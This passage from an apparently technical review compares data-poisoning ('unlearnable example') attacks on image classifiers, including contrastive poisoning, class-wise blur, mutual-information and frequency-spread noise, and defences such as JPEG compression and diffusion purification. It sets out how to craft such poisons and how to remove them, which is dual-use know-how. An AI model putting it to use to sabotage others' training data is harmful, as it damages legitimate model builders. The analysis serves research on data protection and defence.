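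$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CSD}}=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{i,j}} .$$

Suppose the perturbations of cat pictures and dog pictures are each, on average, 2 away from their class average. If the two class averages are 8 apart, the ratio is (2 + 2)/8 = 0.5 and the classes form separate clusters. If they are 3 apart, the ratio is (2 + 2)/3 = 1.33 and the clusters overlap. On CIFAR-10, the measure was 1.74 for error-minimising noise, 0.55 for the synthetic noise, and between 0.52 and 0.71 for the new attack.

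As in contrastive poisoning, the poisoner alternates between updating the surrogate and updating the noise, but PGD now lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CSD}}$, where $\lambda$ weights the second term. That term depends only on the perturbations and labels, not on the images or a network. The first term still comes from a particular contrastive learner, so the attack is only partly independent of the learner.

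The table shows CIFAR-10 results for this combination and three alternatives. Each cell gives the accuracy of supervised learning, then that of the contrastive learner named on the left. Any contrastive loss used to make the noise comes from that same learner.

| Contrastive learner | Contrastive loss alone | Separability alone | Contrastive loss and separability | Contrastive loss and cross-entropy |
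|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.86 / 47.78 | 9.99 / 80.33 | 10.67 / 52.38 | 19.89 / 47.83 |
| MoCo | 92.62 / 44.24 | 9.99 / 79.24 | 10.06 / 63.38 | 13.34 / 50.62 |
| SimSiam | 93.50 / 30.43 | 9.99 / 81.20 | 10.03 / 35.57 | 15.36 / 32.74 |

Separability alone reduces supervised learning to chance, but contrastive learners still reach about 80%. Adding the contrastive loss harms both kinds of learner.

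The last column weakens the case for targeting separability, though. It shows the results when Ren and colleagues combined the contrastive loss with the ordinary supervised loss of error-minimising noise. The higher of the two accuracies was 3 to 13 points lower than with separability. Separability reduced supervised accuracy further, which doesn't affect the worst case, but it left the contrastive learners more accurate. A smaller $\lambda$ might give a better balance. Ren and colleagues prefer separability because it protects better against supervised learning and the noise still works on other datasets.

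They report the two accuracies separately and tested each version only on the contrastive learner they had used to make it. The worst-case results across five learners come from later tests by Wang and colleagues.

The protection against contrastive learning also disappears when most of the data is clean. Ren and colleagues perturbed a single class of CIFAR-10 with the SimCLR version of their noise. A supervised model then recognised 0.20% of the clean test images in that class, while SimCLR recognised 93.40%. SimCLR probably learned good features from the nine clean classes that also worked for the tenth. In this test, someone who can perturb only their own photographs is therefore protected from a supervised trainer but has almost no protection from one who uses SimCLR.

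### Blurring each class differently

*CUDA* (2023) gives each class its own convolution filter, a small grid of weights. The poisoner uses it to replace every pixel value with a weighted sum of the values around it, so cats get a slightly different blur from dogs, and a network can learn which blur goes with which label. The method needs no surrogate either. If a filter treats red, green and blue alike, the blur also survives conversion to greyscale, unlike a faint tint.

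A ResNet-18 trained on the blurred CIFAR-10 reached 18.48% accuracy with ordinary training and 44.40% with adversarial training at 4/255. Adversarial training gave over 88% on error-minimising noise, adversarial poisoning and the neural tangent attack. Robust error-minimising noise, designed to withstand adversarial training, limited accuracy to 48.16% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it was more effective than the blur, lowering accuracy to 27.10% compared with 34.34%.

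These comparisons favour the blur, because it can easily exceed the usual perturbation budget of 8. At an edge where a value of 200 meets a value of 40, a filter that takes a tenth of its weight from the darker neighbour lowers the 200 to 184, a change of 16. *DiffUE* (Meerza, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) abandons the pixel budget. It changes a list of 512 numbers that describes the content of an image, then turns the list back into a picture. But it selects the change by lowering the loss of a supervised surrogate, so the method is error-minimising noise applied to the list instead of to the pixels.

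Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, consider the class-wise blur the most robust earlier attack across supervised and self-supervised learning (which uses no labels and includes contrastive learning). But they call its effect on self-supervised learners underwhelming and note that a strong effect severely degrades the images. They attribute the harm to learners to a bias that differs by class and find that the blur produces sub-optimal gradients. Their own attack, Imperfect Restoration Poisoning, is designed to have a strong effect while preserving more image quality. They compared it with eight other attacks on both kinds of learning and report that it is superior, but their abstract gives no accuracy for the strongest learner.

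### Lowering mutual information

Zhu and colleagues turned their explanation of unlearnable examples into an attack. If poisons work by lowering the mutual information between the features of clean images, $Z$, and those of poisoned images, $Z'$, then the poisoner should lower it directly. Mutual information is hard to estimate, so they derived an upper bound. For features that are roughly Gaussian within each class, and with the sign of the entropy term as in their proof (the printed theorem has a plus), it is

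$$I(Z,Z')\;\lesssim\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_Y\big[\log\det\Sigma_Y\big]-H(Z'\mid Z)+\text{constant}.$$

Here $\Sigma_Y$ is the covariance of the poisoned features in class $Y$, which is small when they lie close together, and $H(Z'\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the poisoned features given the clean ones. Zhu and colleagues treat this uncertainty as constant and conclude that the poisoner should make $\Sigma_Y$ small.

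The uncertainty $H(Z'\mid Z)$ isn't constant in general. Halving all $d$ poisoned features lowers the covariance term by $d\log 2$, but it lowers $H(Z'\mid Z)$ by the same amount. The mutual information stays the same because halving the features loses no information. The theorem therefore motivates the attack but doesn't guarantee that it lowers mutual information.

In practice, Zhu and colleagues mostly compare the directions of features, since networks rescale features anyway. If $z_j$ is the feature vector of perturbed image $j$ and $\tau$ is a constant, the main part of their loss is

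$$\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k\neq y_j}\exp(z_j^{\top}z_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_j}\exp(z_j^{\top}z_k/\tau)}\right).$$

It falls when the features of images in the same class point the same way and those of images in different classes point in different directions. This resembles Ren and colleagues' separability, but it applies to a surrogate's features rather than to the noise itself. The surrogate is an ordinary supervised ResNet-18, so the attack still depends on a learner. The attack lowered the estimated mutual information from 0.71 for clean data to 0.50, the lowest of the nine poisons compared.

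They tested the poison on many supervised networks, and the table gives some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10. Autoregressive noise is another poison that needs no surrogate. The last two networks are fully connected, with no convolutions.

| Network | Clean | Error-minimising noise | Autoregressive noise | Transferable Unlearnable Examples | Game Unlearnable Examples | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
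| ResNet-18 | 94.45 | 24.17 | 17.41 | 11.25 | 12.04 | 9.95 |
| Vision transformer | 90.92 | 27.35 | 24.16 | 35.54 | 17.72 | 15.51 |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68 | 26.30 | 73.33 | 28.37 | 13.30 | 10.80 |
| Three-layer network | 62.12 | 28.54 | 62.02 | 56.55 | 16.97 | 14.16 |
| Two-layer network | 56.15 | 32.50 | 56.75 | 48.75 | 22.08 | 17.82 |

The mutual-information poison lowers accuracy the most on every network here, and no network trained on it exceeds 17.82%. A linear classifier trained on it reached 36.60%, but that classifier is hardly competitive, since it reaches only 39.13% when trained on clean data.

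A linear classifier can perfectly separate the noise from Transferable Unlearnable Examples, yet that noise barely affected the three-layer network, which reached 56.55%. This is probably because Zhu and colleagues measured separability without augmentations, whereas training normally includes random crops and flips, which move the noise around. Convolutional networks are much better than fully connected ones at recognising a pattern that has moved.

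They have much less evidence on contrastive learning. When they added the strong augmentations that Wang and colleagues had used, SimCLR reached 52.84% accuracy on the resulting poison, compared with 56.32% on Transferable Unlearnable Examples and 89.54% on error-minimising noise. They don't report SimCLR's accuracy without the added augmentations, or test any other contrastive learner. In Wang and colleagues' earlier tests, SimCLR reached only 52.4% on error-minimising noise with strong augmentations, so the augmentations may account for nearly all of the effect.

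Zhu and colleagues report a "worst-case" accuracy of 86.18%, but this is the highest accuracy across several defences against unlearnable data, not across supervised and contrastive learners.

### Spreading the noise over all frequencies

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as the overall shape of a cat, and high frequencies describe fine detail, such as its fur. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *FUSE* that several poisons depend heavily on high frequencies. They applied a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, to poisoned CIFAR-10 images before training a ResNet-18. The filter raised the model's accuracy from 10.03% to 52.16% when the poison was Transferable Unlearnable Examples, and from 13.54% to 54.16% when it was synthetic separable noise.

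The second result is surprising because a filter that keeps half the frequency range leaves most of a pattern of 8 by 8 blocks intact. Perhaps the network had relied on the sharp edges between the blocks.

Cai and colleagues want noise that works in every frequency band. They train a generator, and at each step they erase a random band from the perturbed image and require the surrogate's loss to be low on what remains. They also reward noise whose energy is spread out. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which converts an image into its frequencies, and $B$ is a mask that sets one band to zero, this part of the objective is

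$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\Big(f_\theta\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(B\odot\mathcal{F}(x+\delta))\big),\,y\Big)-H(\delta),\qquad H(\delta)=-\sum_{u,v}P(u,v)\log P(u,v),$$

where $P(u,v)$ is the share of the noise's energy at frequency $(u,v)$. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 frequencies, so $H$ is 0 when all the energy is at one of them and about 6.9 when every frequency has an equal share. A further part of the objective pushes the surrogate to make the same prediction from the low frequencies as from the high ones.

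With this noise, the ResNet-18 reached 9.41% accuracy without the filter and 10.13% with it. When Cai and colleagues left out the random erasing and the entropy term, accuracy on the filtered images was 57.35%, so these two components provide most of the protection against the filter. Adversarial training reached only 10.80%. When Cai and colleagues generated noise with a ResNet-18 and trained seven other networks on the resulting data, the highest accuracy was 15.52%, for a Swin transformer, which reached 49.79% on Transferable Unlearnable Examples.

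All of those learners are supervised, and the experiments include no contrastive learner trained from scratch. The closest is CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, which reached 86.24% after fine-tuning on the poisoned data and 90.52% on clean data.

The method might help against the random crops of contrastive learning, because enlarging a crop turns fine detail into coarser detail, and noise that works at every frequency should survive that. But it offers no obvious defence against greyscale conversion, the augmentation that does most to protect SimCLR from error-minimising noise. Greyscale conversion removes colour rather than a frequency band, so a cue made of tints could cover all frequencies evenly and still vanish.

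### Other datasets are not other learners

In this literature, "transferable" can also mean that noise made for one set of images works on different images, so the poisoner doesn't have to compute it again.

Ren and colleagues tested this by exchanging perturbations between images of the same class. With error-minimising noise, a supervised model's accuracy rose from 15.88% to 30.74%, while with the SimCLR version of their own noise it stayed at about 10%. They then added noise made for CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Supervised learning reached 11.72% accuracy with their noise, compared with 79.25% with noise made by combining contrastive loss and cross-entropy. So targeting separability has an advantage over the simpler combination, because it ties the noise to the labels rather than to the pictures.

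When the new dataset has more images or classes than the old one, they mix existing perturbations:

$$\delta'=\alpha\,\delta_i+(1-\alpha)\,\delta_j,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

Mixing two perturbations from the same class produces a perturbation for another image of that class, while mixing across classes produces one for a new class. The mixture always stays within the budget. For example, if one perturbation raises a red value by 8 and the other lowers it by 4, mixing them equally raises it by 2. Mixing extended the noise from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 to the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, where supervised accuracy fell to between 5.10% and 10.53%.

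Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator*, pursue this kind of transfer further. Their generator produces a perturbation for any image in a single pass. While training it, they alter the source images to imitate unfamiliar data, and they use a contrastive loss to match each perturbation to its class label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PLC}}=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(S_{i,y_i})}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(S_{i,k})},$$

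where $S_{i,k}$ is the similarity between perturbation $i$ and label $k$, $B$ is the number of images in a batch, and $K$ is the number of classes. This is another way to make the noise separable by class.

Li, Cai and colleagues define five test scenarios: data like the training data, the same classes in another visual style, different classes, a different image resolution, and a different network architecture. They report accuracy near chance in the first and third. Only the last scenario changes the learner, and it changes the architecture, which matters much less than the loss and the augmentations. They use a contrastive loss to help make the noise, but none of the scenarios tests the noise on a contrastive learner.

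*MTL-UE* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to supervised training of one model on several tasks at once. It also uses a generator, which takes in label information and a learned representation of each class.

### Is any one property necessary?

Perturbations don't have to be linearly separable to work as a poison. Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to autoregressive noise, and it classified only 42.09% of the perturbations correctly, yet a ResNet-18 trained on images with that noise reached only 17.41% accuracy. Adversarial poisoning is less clear-cut, because the linear classifier got 86.53% of its perturbations right but only 56.96% of the perturbed images, not far above the 47.99% for clean images. Across the poisons they compared, the separability of the noise had almost no rank correlation with the damage (0.03). That figure may understate the importance of separability,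 since most of the poisons were over 90% separable and so hardly differed.

Separable noise is neither sufficient nor necessary for poisoning contrastive learners. SimCLR still reaches 80.33% accuracy when trained on data with noise made only for separability, while contrastive poisoning lowers its accuracy much more with noise that mixes the classes together.

More of the successful poisons come with lower mutual information, but Zhu and colleagues measured it only in supervised networks. The success of their own attack doesn't settle the matter either, because a linear classifier correctly labels 99.89% of its perturbations, so separability could also explain much of the damage.

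Autoregressive noise also shows that choosing a property of the perturbation can, in effect, mean choosing which learners to target. Each value in the noise follows from neighbouring values by a rule that differs between classes. A small convolution filter can detect such a rule anywhere in the image, whereas a fully connected network has to learn it separately for each position. The two fully connected networks trained on images with this noise had accuracy within one percentage point of what they reached with clean training data.

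## How far can the reported worst-case figures be trusted?

Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested many of the same attacks on the same datasets, so a reader can check one paper's results against the other's. The table gives the highest accuracy that any of five learners (supervised learning, SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam) reached in each paper. It leaves out supervised contrastive learning, which only Liu and colleagues included in their main comparison.

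| Attack | CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-targeted adversarial poisoning | 53.8 | 76.66 | 28.8 | 28.97 |
| Contrastive poisoning (SimCLR) | 94.5 | 93.80 | 74.7 | 73.24 |
| Contrastive poisoning (MoCo) | 94.5 | 93.46 | 74.4 | 73.35 |
| Contrastive poisoning (BYOL) | 41.8 | 93.72 | 74.7 | 73.69 |
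| TUE (SimCLR) | 79.5 | 88.31 | 40.6 | 55.41 |
| AUE | 58.2 | 64.79 | 19.2 | 63.20 |
| T-AAP | 43.3 | 48.61 | 21.3 | 21.37 |
| UT-AAP | 35.5 | 41.58 | – | – |

Eleven of the fifteen pairs differ by less than nine points. The other four differ by 15 to 52 points, and two of those gaps are large enough to decide whether an attack ranks as a leading one or as nearly useless. AUE has the lowest worst-case accuracy of any attack Wang and colleagues tried on CIFAR-100, but Liu and colleagues found that BYOL reached 63.20% on it. Contrastive poisoning made with BYOL looks slightly better than T-AAP on CIFAR-10 in one paper and fails completely in the other.

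Random variation between training runs is much too small to explain this. When Fowl and colleagues trained five architectures on adversarial poisons, the error margins never exceeded 1.23 points. Regenerating the poison could add more variation, but Wang and colleagues did not measure this because they averaged three training runs on each finished CIFAR poison.

### Differences in set-up

Wang and colleagues train their supervised models for 200 epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.5 and falls smoothly. Liu and colleagues train theirs for 100 epochs, starting at 0.1 and dividing the rate by ten three times. A longer run gives a network more time to fit the poison, which could explain some small gaps, such as supervised accuracies of 29.7% and 35.60% on UT-AAP. It seems a weak explanation for the larger gap for TUE on CIFAR-10, where the supervised accuracies were 10.6% and 29.37%.

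The contrastive set-ups are almost the same. Both groups train for 1,000 epochs, fit the linear classifier for another 100, and use the same starting learning rates for SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL. Only SimSiam's rate differs between the papers, at 0.1 in one and 0.5 in the other.

None of these differences explains the result for AUE on CIFAR-100. BYOL is the worst case in both papers, so neither the supervised schedule nor the extra learner matters. Each learner's accuracy differs between the papers by less than four points on clean CIFAR-100 and, in an even better check, by at most two points on T-AAP for all five learners. The learners therefore seem equivalent across the papers, and the two AUE poisons were probably different.

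The AUE poison that Liu and colleagues made barely affected contrastive learning. All four unsupervised contrastive learners came within 2.5 points of their accuracy on clean data, and SimCLR did better on AUE (61.11%) than on ordinary error-minimising noise (55.26%). One possible cause is weaker augmentation during poison generation. Wang and colleagues found that stronger augmentation raises supervised accuracy a little and lowers SimCLR's a lot. Liu and colleagues' poison differs from theirs in the opposite direction, with lower supervised accuracy (3.37% against 6.9%) and far higher contrastive accuracy. TinyImageNet and MiniImageNet show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues used full augmentation strength on all three of these datasets but a strength of 0.6 on CIFAR-10, where the papers roughly agree. Liu and colleagues don't state which strength they used, so this explanation is a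 guess.

The 11.0% supervised accuracy on contrastive poisoning made with BYOL is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues state that they study noise made separately for each image. Accidentally using class-wise noise instead could explain the 11.0%, since He and colleagues measured 10.1% on the class-wise version, but it doesn't fit the other results in the disputed test. SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL scored between 32.7% and 41.8% in that test, compared with between 56.9% and 61.8% on the class-wise noise of He and colleagues. The training schedule can't be the cause, because the same supervised learner reached 94.5% on the SimCLR and MoCo versions. Until someone repeats the test, 93.72% is the safer figure, since it fits what both groups found for the other versions and for the BYOL version on CIFAR-100.

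For class-targeted adversarial poisoning, the reported figures agree closely on CIFAR-100 but differ by 23 points on CIFAR-10, the opposite of the pattern for AUE. Liu and colleagues' results for this poison also conflict between the 2023 and 2024 versions of their paper. Supervised contrastive learning went from 19.39% to 60.62%, and SimCLR from 60.29% to 75.33%. Ordinary supervised accuracy is 6.94% in both versions, which suggests that the poison was the same. The 2024 version does not explain the change.

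A third group can also get a different result from a test on which two papers agree. On CIFAR-10 poisoned with TUE, SimCLR reached 48.1% and 47.46% accuracy in the two papers compared here, but 56.32% in tests by Zhu and colleagues.

Some attacks lead their rivals by no more than these differences between papers. On CIFAR-10, the 2024 version of Transferable Poisoning beats T-AAP by seven points, while the two groups' worst-case figures for T-AAP differ by five points. Across the five shared learners, Transferable Poisoning has a worst case of 38.61%, which is better than the 41.58% Liu and colleagues measured for UT-AAP but worse than the 35.5% Wang and colleagues measured.

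### The first version of Transferable Poisoning

Transferable Poisoning itself shows how a worst case can change once other people test it. The 2023 version combined adversarial poisoning with contrastive poisoning. Liu and colleagues chose these two because both produce mostly high-frequency noise, and they expected similar kinds of noise to interfere less with each other. They first trained a supervised network on clean images for 40 epochs and kept it fixed. They then repeated three steps for 250 epochs:

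1. Take one PGD step on each perturbation, so that the fixed network sees the next class on the list.
2. Train a second network for one pass over the perturbed images with SimCLR's loss.
3. Keep that network fixed and take five PGD steps on the perturbations to lower SimCLR's loss.

On CIFAR-10, supervised learning reached 8.98% accuracy, SimSiam 17.14%, SimCLR 28.39%, supervised contrastive learning 30.85% and FixMatch 32.60%. The FixMatch figure, the worst case, was more than 27 points below the best rival's worst case. The poison also remained fairly effective on other architectures, where the worst case rose to at most 36.68%.

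Only two of the five learners used unsupervised contrastive learning, and the poisoner had used one of those two to make the noise. When Wang and colleagues tested the attack, SimCLR reached 31.4%, close to the original figure, but BYOL reached 61.8%. The 2023 version had not tested BYOL, so this result nearly doubled the worst case without contradicting any earlier measurement. On CIFAR-100, the worst case rose from 18.36% over the original five learners to 27.0% with BYOL.

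The MoCo results conflict. Liu and colleagues reported 28.05% accuracy in a separate test, while Wang and colleagues measured 54.1%. The higher figure is more plausible because noise made with SimCLR has otherwise transferred poorly to MoCo. In three papers, contrastive poisoning made with SimCLR left MoCo at 69.3%, 78.68% and 82.0%. If 28.05% were right, the 2023 attack would have hurt MoCo slightly more than SimCLR, the learner it was designed for.

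The two-model variant with adversarial noise that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 closely resembles their 2023 attack, but SimCLR reached 56.52% accuracy against it, about twice the 2023 figure. The variant used the alignment and uniformity loss instead of SimCLR's own, and it may have used a different balance of contrastive and adversarial steps. In the 2023 tests, reducing the number of contrastive steps per adversarial step from five to one raised SimCLR's accuracy from 28.39% to 39.01%.

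#### The missing FixMatch test

The 2023 version also reports a result that gives reason for caution about the method that replaced it. Liu and colleagues replaced the adversarial noise in the supervised part with error-minimising noise. With this poison, FixMatch reached 94.66% accuracy, compared with 95.08% on clean data, and ordinary supervised learning reached 51.44%. They called this variant "weak transferable poisoning" and presented its failure as evidence for using adversarial noise.

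The 2024 version uses error-minimising noise in a changed method and no longer tests FixMatch. The new method may well do better than the old variant, since it holds supervised learning to 37.34% accuracy and error-minimising noise alone had held FixMatch to 32.24%. But the older results give good reason to worry, because FixMatch reached over 94% on contrastive poisoning alone and on both of the simple sums of contrastive and adversarial noise. The reported worst case of 41.72% therefore leaves out a learner that had almost completely defeated the most similar method.

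Training FixMatch on the 2024 poison would settle the matter. Wang and colleagues found that FixMatch reached only 18.7% on T-AAP, so if it reached 90% on the 2024 poison, T-AAP would be a much better choice.

### When some of the data is clean

The figures so far assume that the poisoner has altered every training image. Leaving 5% of CIFAR-10's training images clean (2,500 of 50,000) undoes most of the damage to supervised learning. Wang and colleagues found that its accuracy rose from 18.9% to 75.6% with AUE, from 9.2% to 82.1% with T-AAP, and from 29.7% to 84.2% with UT-AAP. UT-AAP has the lowest worst-case accuracy of the three when all the data is poisoned, but AUE is the most effective against both supervised learning and SimCLR when 5% is clean.

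These accuracies don't show how much of the result comes from the poisoned images. To measure that, we also need the accuracy from training on the clean images alone. Suppose a trainer gets 82% from a mixture in which a tenth of the images are clean, compared with about 95% from an entirely clean dataset. If the clean tenth alone also gives 82%, the poisoned images have added nothing, so their owner has made them useless even though accuracy fell by only 13 points. If the clean tenth alone gives 70%, the poisoned images have added 12 points, and the protection has partly failed.

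The right baseline is therefore the accuracy of a model trained only on the clean images. A poison can push accuracy below this baseline only if the trainer fails to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones, because a trainer who can separate them can discard the poisoned ones. Training without them counts as one more learner in the min-max problem, and the poisoner's worst case over any set that includes this learner can't be lower than the baseline.

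He and colleagues measured this baseline for SimCLR, but Wang and colleagues did not. Putting their results together gives a rough comparison, since SimCLR's accuracy on fully clean CIFAR-10 was 91.8% in one paper and 91.3% in the other:

| Share poisoned | Clean part alone | Contrastive poisoning | AUE | T-AAP | UT-AAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 44.9 | 52.4 | 39.1 | 32.3 |
| 90% | 70.6 | 59.1 | 74.5 | 82.1 | 79.9 |
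| 80% | 78.6 | 72.2 | 79.7 | 85.5 | 83.9 |

With a tenth of the data clean, images poisoned with T-AAP seem to raise SimCLR's accuracy by 11.5 points over the clean part alone. AUE images add about four points, while contrastive poisoning does active harm. This fits the finding that adversarial poisons contain useful features under the wrong labels, which a contrastive learner can exploit once it has some clean images. (He and colleagues fit their linear classifier to clean images, which Wang and colleagues did not do in these tests, so differences of a few points mean little.)

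The harm from contrastive poisoning fades as the share of clean images grows. With half the images poisoned, SimCLR reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 85.2% on the clean half alone, and with a fifth poisoned the difference disappeared. Adding images poisoned with the class-wise version made SimCLR more accurate at every mixture He and colleagues tried.

Liu and colleagues included the baseline in both versions of their paper. In 2023, they found that FixMatch did better on a partly poisoned dataset than on its clean part alone. They attribute this to FixMatch's ability to use clean images among its unlabelled data.

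An attack can be designed for mixtures. Zhe and Sakuma (2024), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, argue that the usual two-level problem works against itself when some data is clean. The poisoner tries to raise the loss on clean images, while training on the clean part of the mixture lowers that same loss. Their Parameter Matching Attack gives the poisoner a fixed target instead. The poisoner trains a deliberately bad model on some clean images together with the owner's images under random wrong labels, then looks for perturbations that lead ordinary training to similar parameters:

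$$\min_{\delta}\; d\big(\theta^*(C\cup P_\delta),\,\theta_{\text{bad}}\big).$$

Here $C$ is the clean data, $P_\delta$ the poisoned release, $\theta^*$ the result of training on both, and $d$ a distance between parameters. The poisoner trains both models side by side and adjusts the perturbations at each step to bring the models closer. The poisoner doesn't know which clean images the trainer has, so it uses other images from the same distribution instead.

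Zhe and Sakuma report that their attack lowers accuracy by more than 30% on mixtures of clean and poisoned images, which none of the seven attacks they compared it with achieved. On CIFAR-10, a drop of that size from about 94% would leave a model well below the 82.30% that Fowl and colleagues got by training on only a clean tenth of the data. Mixing in the poisoned images would then harm the model, but a trainer who knew their source would leave them out. The formulation assumes that the trainer minimises a supervised loss, so the effect on contrastive learning remains an open question.

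### How much the budget matters

Most of the comparisons use a budget of 8/255. The next table gives CIFAR-10 results at other budgets. Each figure is the higher of the accuracies of supervised learning and SimCLR, the two learners for which both groups published results.

| Poison | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUE | 70.1 | 52.4 | – |
| T-AAP | 66.6 | 39.1 | – |
| UT-AAP | 59.8 | 32.3 | – |
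| Transferable Poisoning, 2023 | 51.87 | 28.39 | 26.73 |
| Transferable Poisoning, 2024 | 54.54 | 37.34 | 32.73 |

Halving the budget raises accuracy by 17 to 28 points, which is more than most of the differences between attacks. It may also change how the attacks rank. UT-AAP looks five points better than the 2024 version of Transferable Poisoning at 8/255 and five points worse at 4/255, although these figures come from different laboratories. At 2/255, SimCLR reaches at least 84.8% accuracy against all three attacks by Wang and colleagues.

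Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 reduces accuracy much less than doubling it from 4/255 to 8/255, and can raise it for an individual learner. SimSiam's accuracy on the 2023 poison fell from 59.90% at 4/255 to 17.14% at 8/255, then rose to 22.96% at 16/255.

The noise budget may matter less for large images than results on small ones suggest. On CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues found that halving the budget to 4/255 raised the accuracy of a supervised ResNet-18 trained on class-targeted adversarial poisons from 7.25% to 23.79%. On ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 1.45% to 3.57%, perhaps because larger images have more values to adjust. Neither group published contrastive results on large images at smaller budgets, so an owner of high-resolution photographs can't tell how faint the noise could be and still work against SimCLR.

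### What a sound report would state

A paper that reports a worst-case accuracy should list every learner it tested, with the settings of each and the data used for linear probing. The list should include several contrastive learners that the poisoner did not use to make the noise, and any learner that has already defeated a closely related method. Reporting every accuracy, not just the highest, also lets readers catch errors. For example, the 2023 version of Transferable Poisoning gives 92.13% as the maximum for the sum of two half-budget poisons, although FixMatch reached 94.99% on it.

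Researchers who rebuild a rival attack should compare their results with the original ones and report any large gap. The code for Wang and colleagues' attacks is public, but two people can run the same code with different settings. Releasing the perturbed images would help more, because another group could then train its own learners on the same poison and find out whether a gap like the one for AUE on CIFAR-100 comes from the poison or from the training.

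The published worst-case results for T-AAP on CIFAR-10 are nearly complete. With every image perturbed by up to 8/255, BYOL was the most accurate of seven learners at 43.3%. A second group tested six of the seven and also found BYOL the most accurate, at 48.61%. At 4/255, SimCLR reached 66.6%. With 5% of the images clean, supervised learning reached 82.1%. The results still lack the accuracy of supervised learning on the clean 5% alone, and the spread in accuracy when the poisoner generates the noise again from a new random start.

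## What happens when the trainer cleans the data or starts from a pretrained model?

Wang and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 images with T-AAP, and none of seven learners trained on them exceeded 43.3% accuracy. When the team ran the same images through a diffusion model before training, ordinary supervised learning reached 88.0%. A trainer who cleans the images first or starts from pretrained weights counts as another learner in the min-max problem. Including such trainers greatly raises the poisoner's worst case, which is the highest accuracy any learner reaches.

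### How cleaning removes the noise

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step, with larger steps for fine detail and colour, which people notice less. Suppose the step for one fine pattern is 40. A strength of 85 in the clean image and 95 in the poisoned one both become 80, so the two images no longer differ in that pattern.

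Gaussian blur replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of the values around it, so it removes fine patterns and leaves broad ones. For example, if the weights along a row are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, noise that alternates between +8 and −8 averages to zero, while a uniform patch of +8 stays at +8.

In diffusion purification, the trainer adds enough random noise to a poisoned image to mask the perturbation. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise step by step, then restores the image, keeping its subject but generating new fine detail. This trainer also relies on outside data, because the diffusion model was trained on other photographs.

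Adversarial training changes the training instead of the images. At every step the trainer uses PGD to find the change $\delta_i^a$, within a radius $\rho_a$, that raises the loss most, and trains on the result:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i^a\|_\infty\le\rho_a}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\delta_i^a),\,y_i\big).$$

If $\rho_a$ is at least as large as the poisoner's budget, one of the allowed changes is $\delta_i^a=-\delta_i$, which restores the clean image. The maximum is then never smaller than the loss on the clean image, so a network can make it small only by fitting the clean images too. (PGD finds the maximum only approximately.)

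### What cleaning recovers

The table gives supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last two columns come from Liu and colleagues. The others come from Wang and colleagues, who did not publish clean-data accuracies under each defence. TUE is the SimCLR version, and UEraser is the variant that picks the augmentation with the highest loss.

| Defence | AUE | T-AAP | UT-AAP | TUE | Transferable Poisoning | Clean data |
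|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 9.2 | 29.7 | 10.6 | 37.34 | 94.59 |
| JPEG compression | 84.9 | 84.3 | 84.0 | 82.1 | 82.43 | 85.15 |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 79.6 | 81.7 | 84.42 | 85.06 |
| Diffusion purification | 85.0 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 83.2 | – | – |
| UEraser | 72.8 | 79.5 | 85.8 | 93.2 | 73.27 | 79.88 |

JPEG compression raises accuracy on AUE from 18.9% to 84.9%, almost the same as the 85.15% that a model reaches on compressed clean images, so the noise has hardly any effect left. Accuracy is still about ten points lower than with uncompressed clean images, but only because compression also removes useful detail.

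Cleaning also nearly erases the differences between attacks. Across the five standard learners, the worst cases are 58.6% for AUE, 43.3% for T-AAP and 35.5% for UT-AAP. Including the defences raises them to 85.0%, 88.0% and 86.6%, so AUE goes from the weakest of the three to the strongest. Transferable Poisoning rises from 41.72% to 84.42%, though Liu and colleagues did not try diffusion purification on it.

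The UEraser results conflict. Wang and colleagues got 93.2% on TUE, while Liu and colleagues got 67.98% on TUE and only 79.88% on clean images, so they can't have run it the same way. The other defences give similar results in both papers. JPEG also takes the least compute of them, and the trainer doesn't need to know which poison the images contain. Adversarial training takes far longer than ordinary training.

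For contrastive learning, a simple blur restores much of the accuracy lost to poisoning. It raised SimCLR's accuracy from 52.4% to 69.1% on AUE, from 39.1% to 76.7% on T-AAP and from 32.3% to 78.9% on UT-AAP. Diffusion purification raised accuracy to about 80% or more on all three, while Cutout made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues observed that greyscale conversion weakens low-frequency cues, so noise that works against contrastive learning tends to be high-frequency. Blur is therefore effective against it. To survive both greyscale conversion and blur, a poison needs either a broad pattern of light and dark or noise spread over all frequencies, as in *FUSE*.

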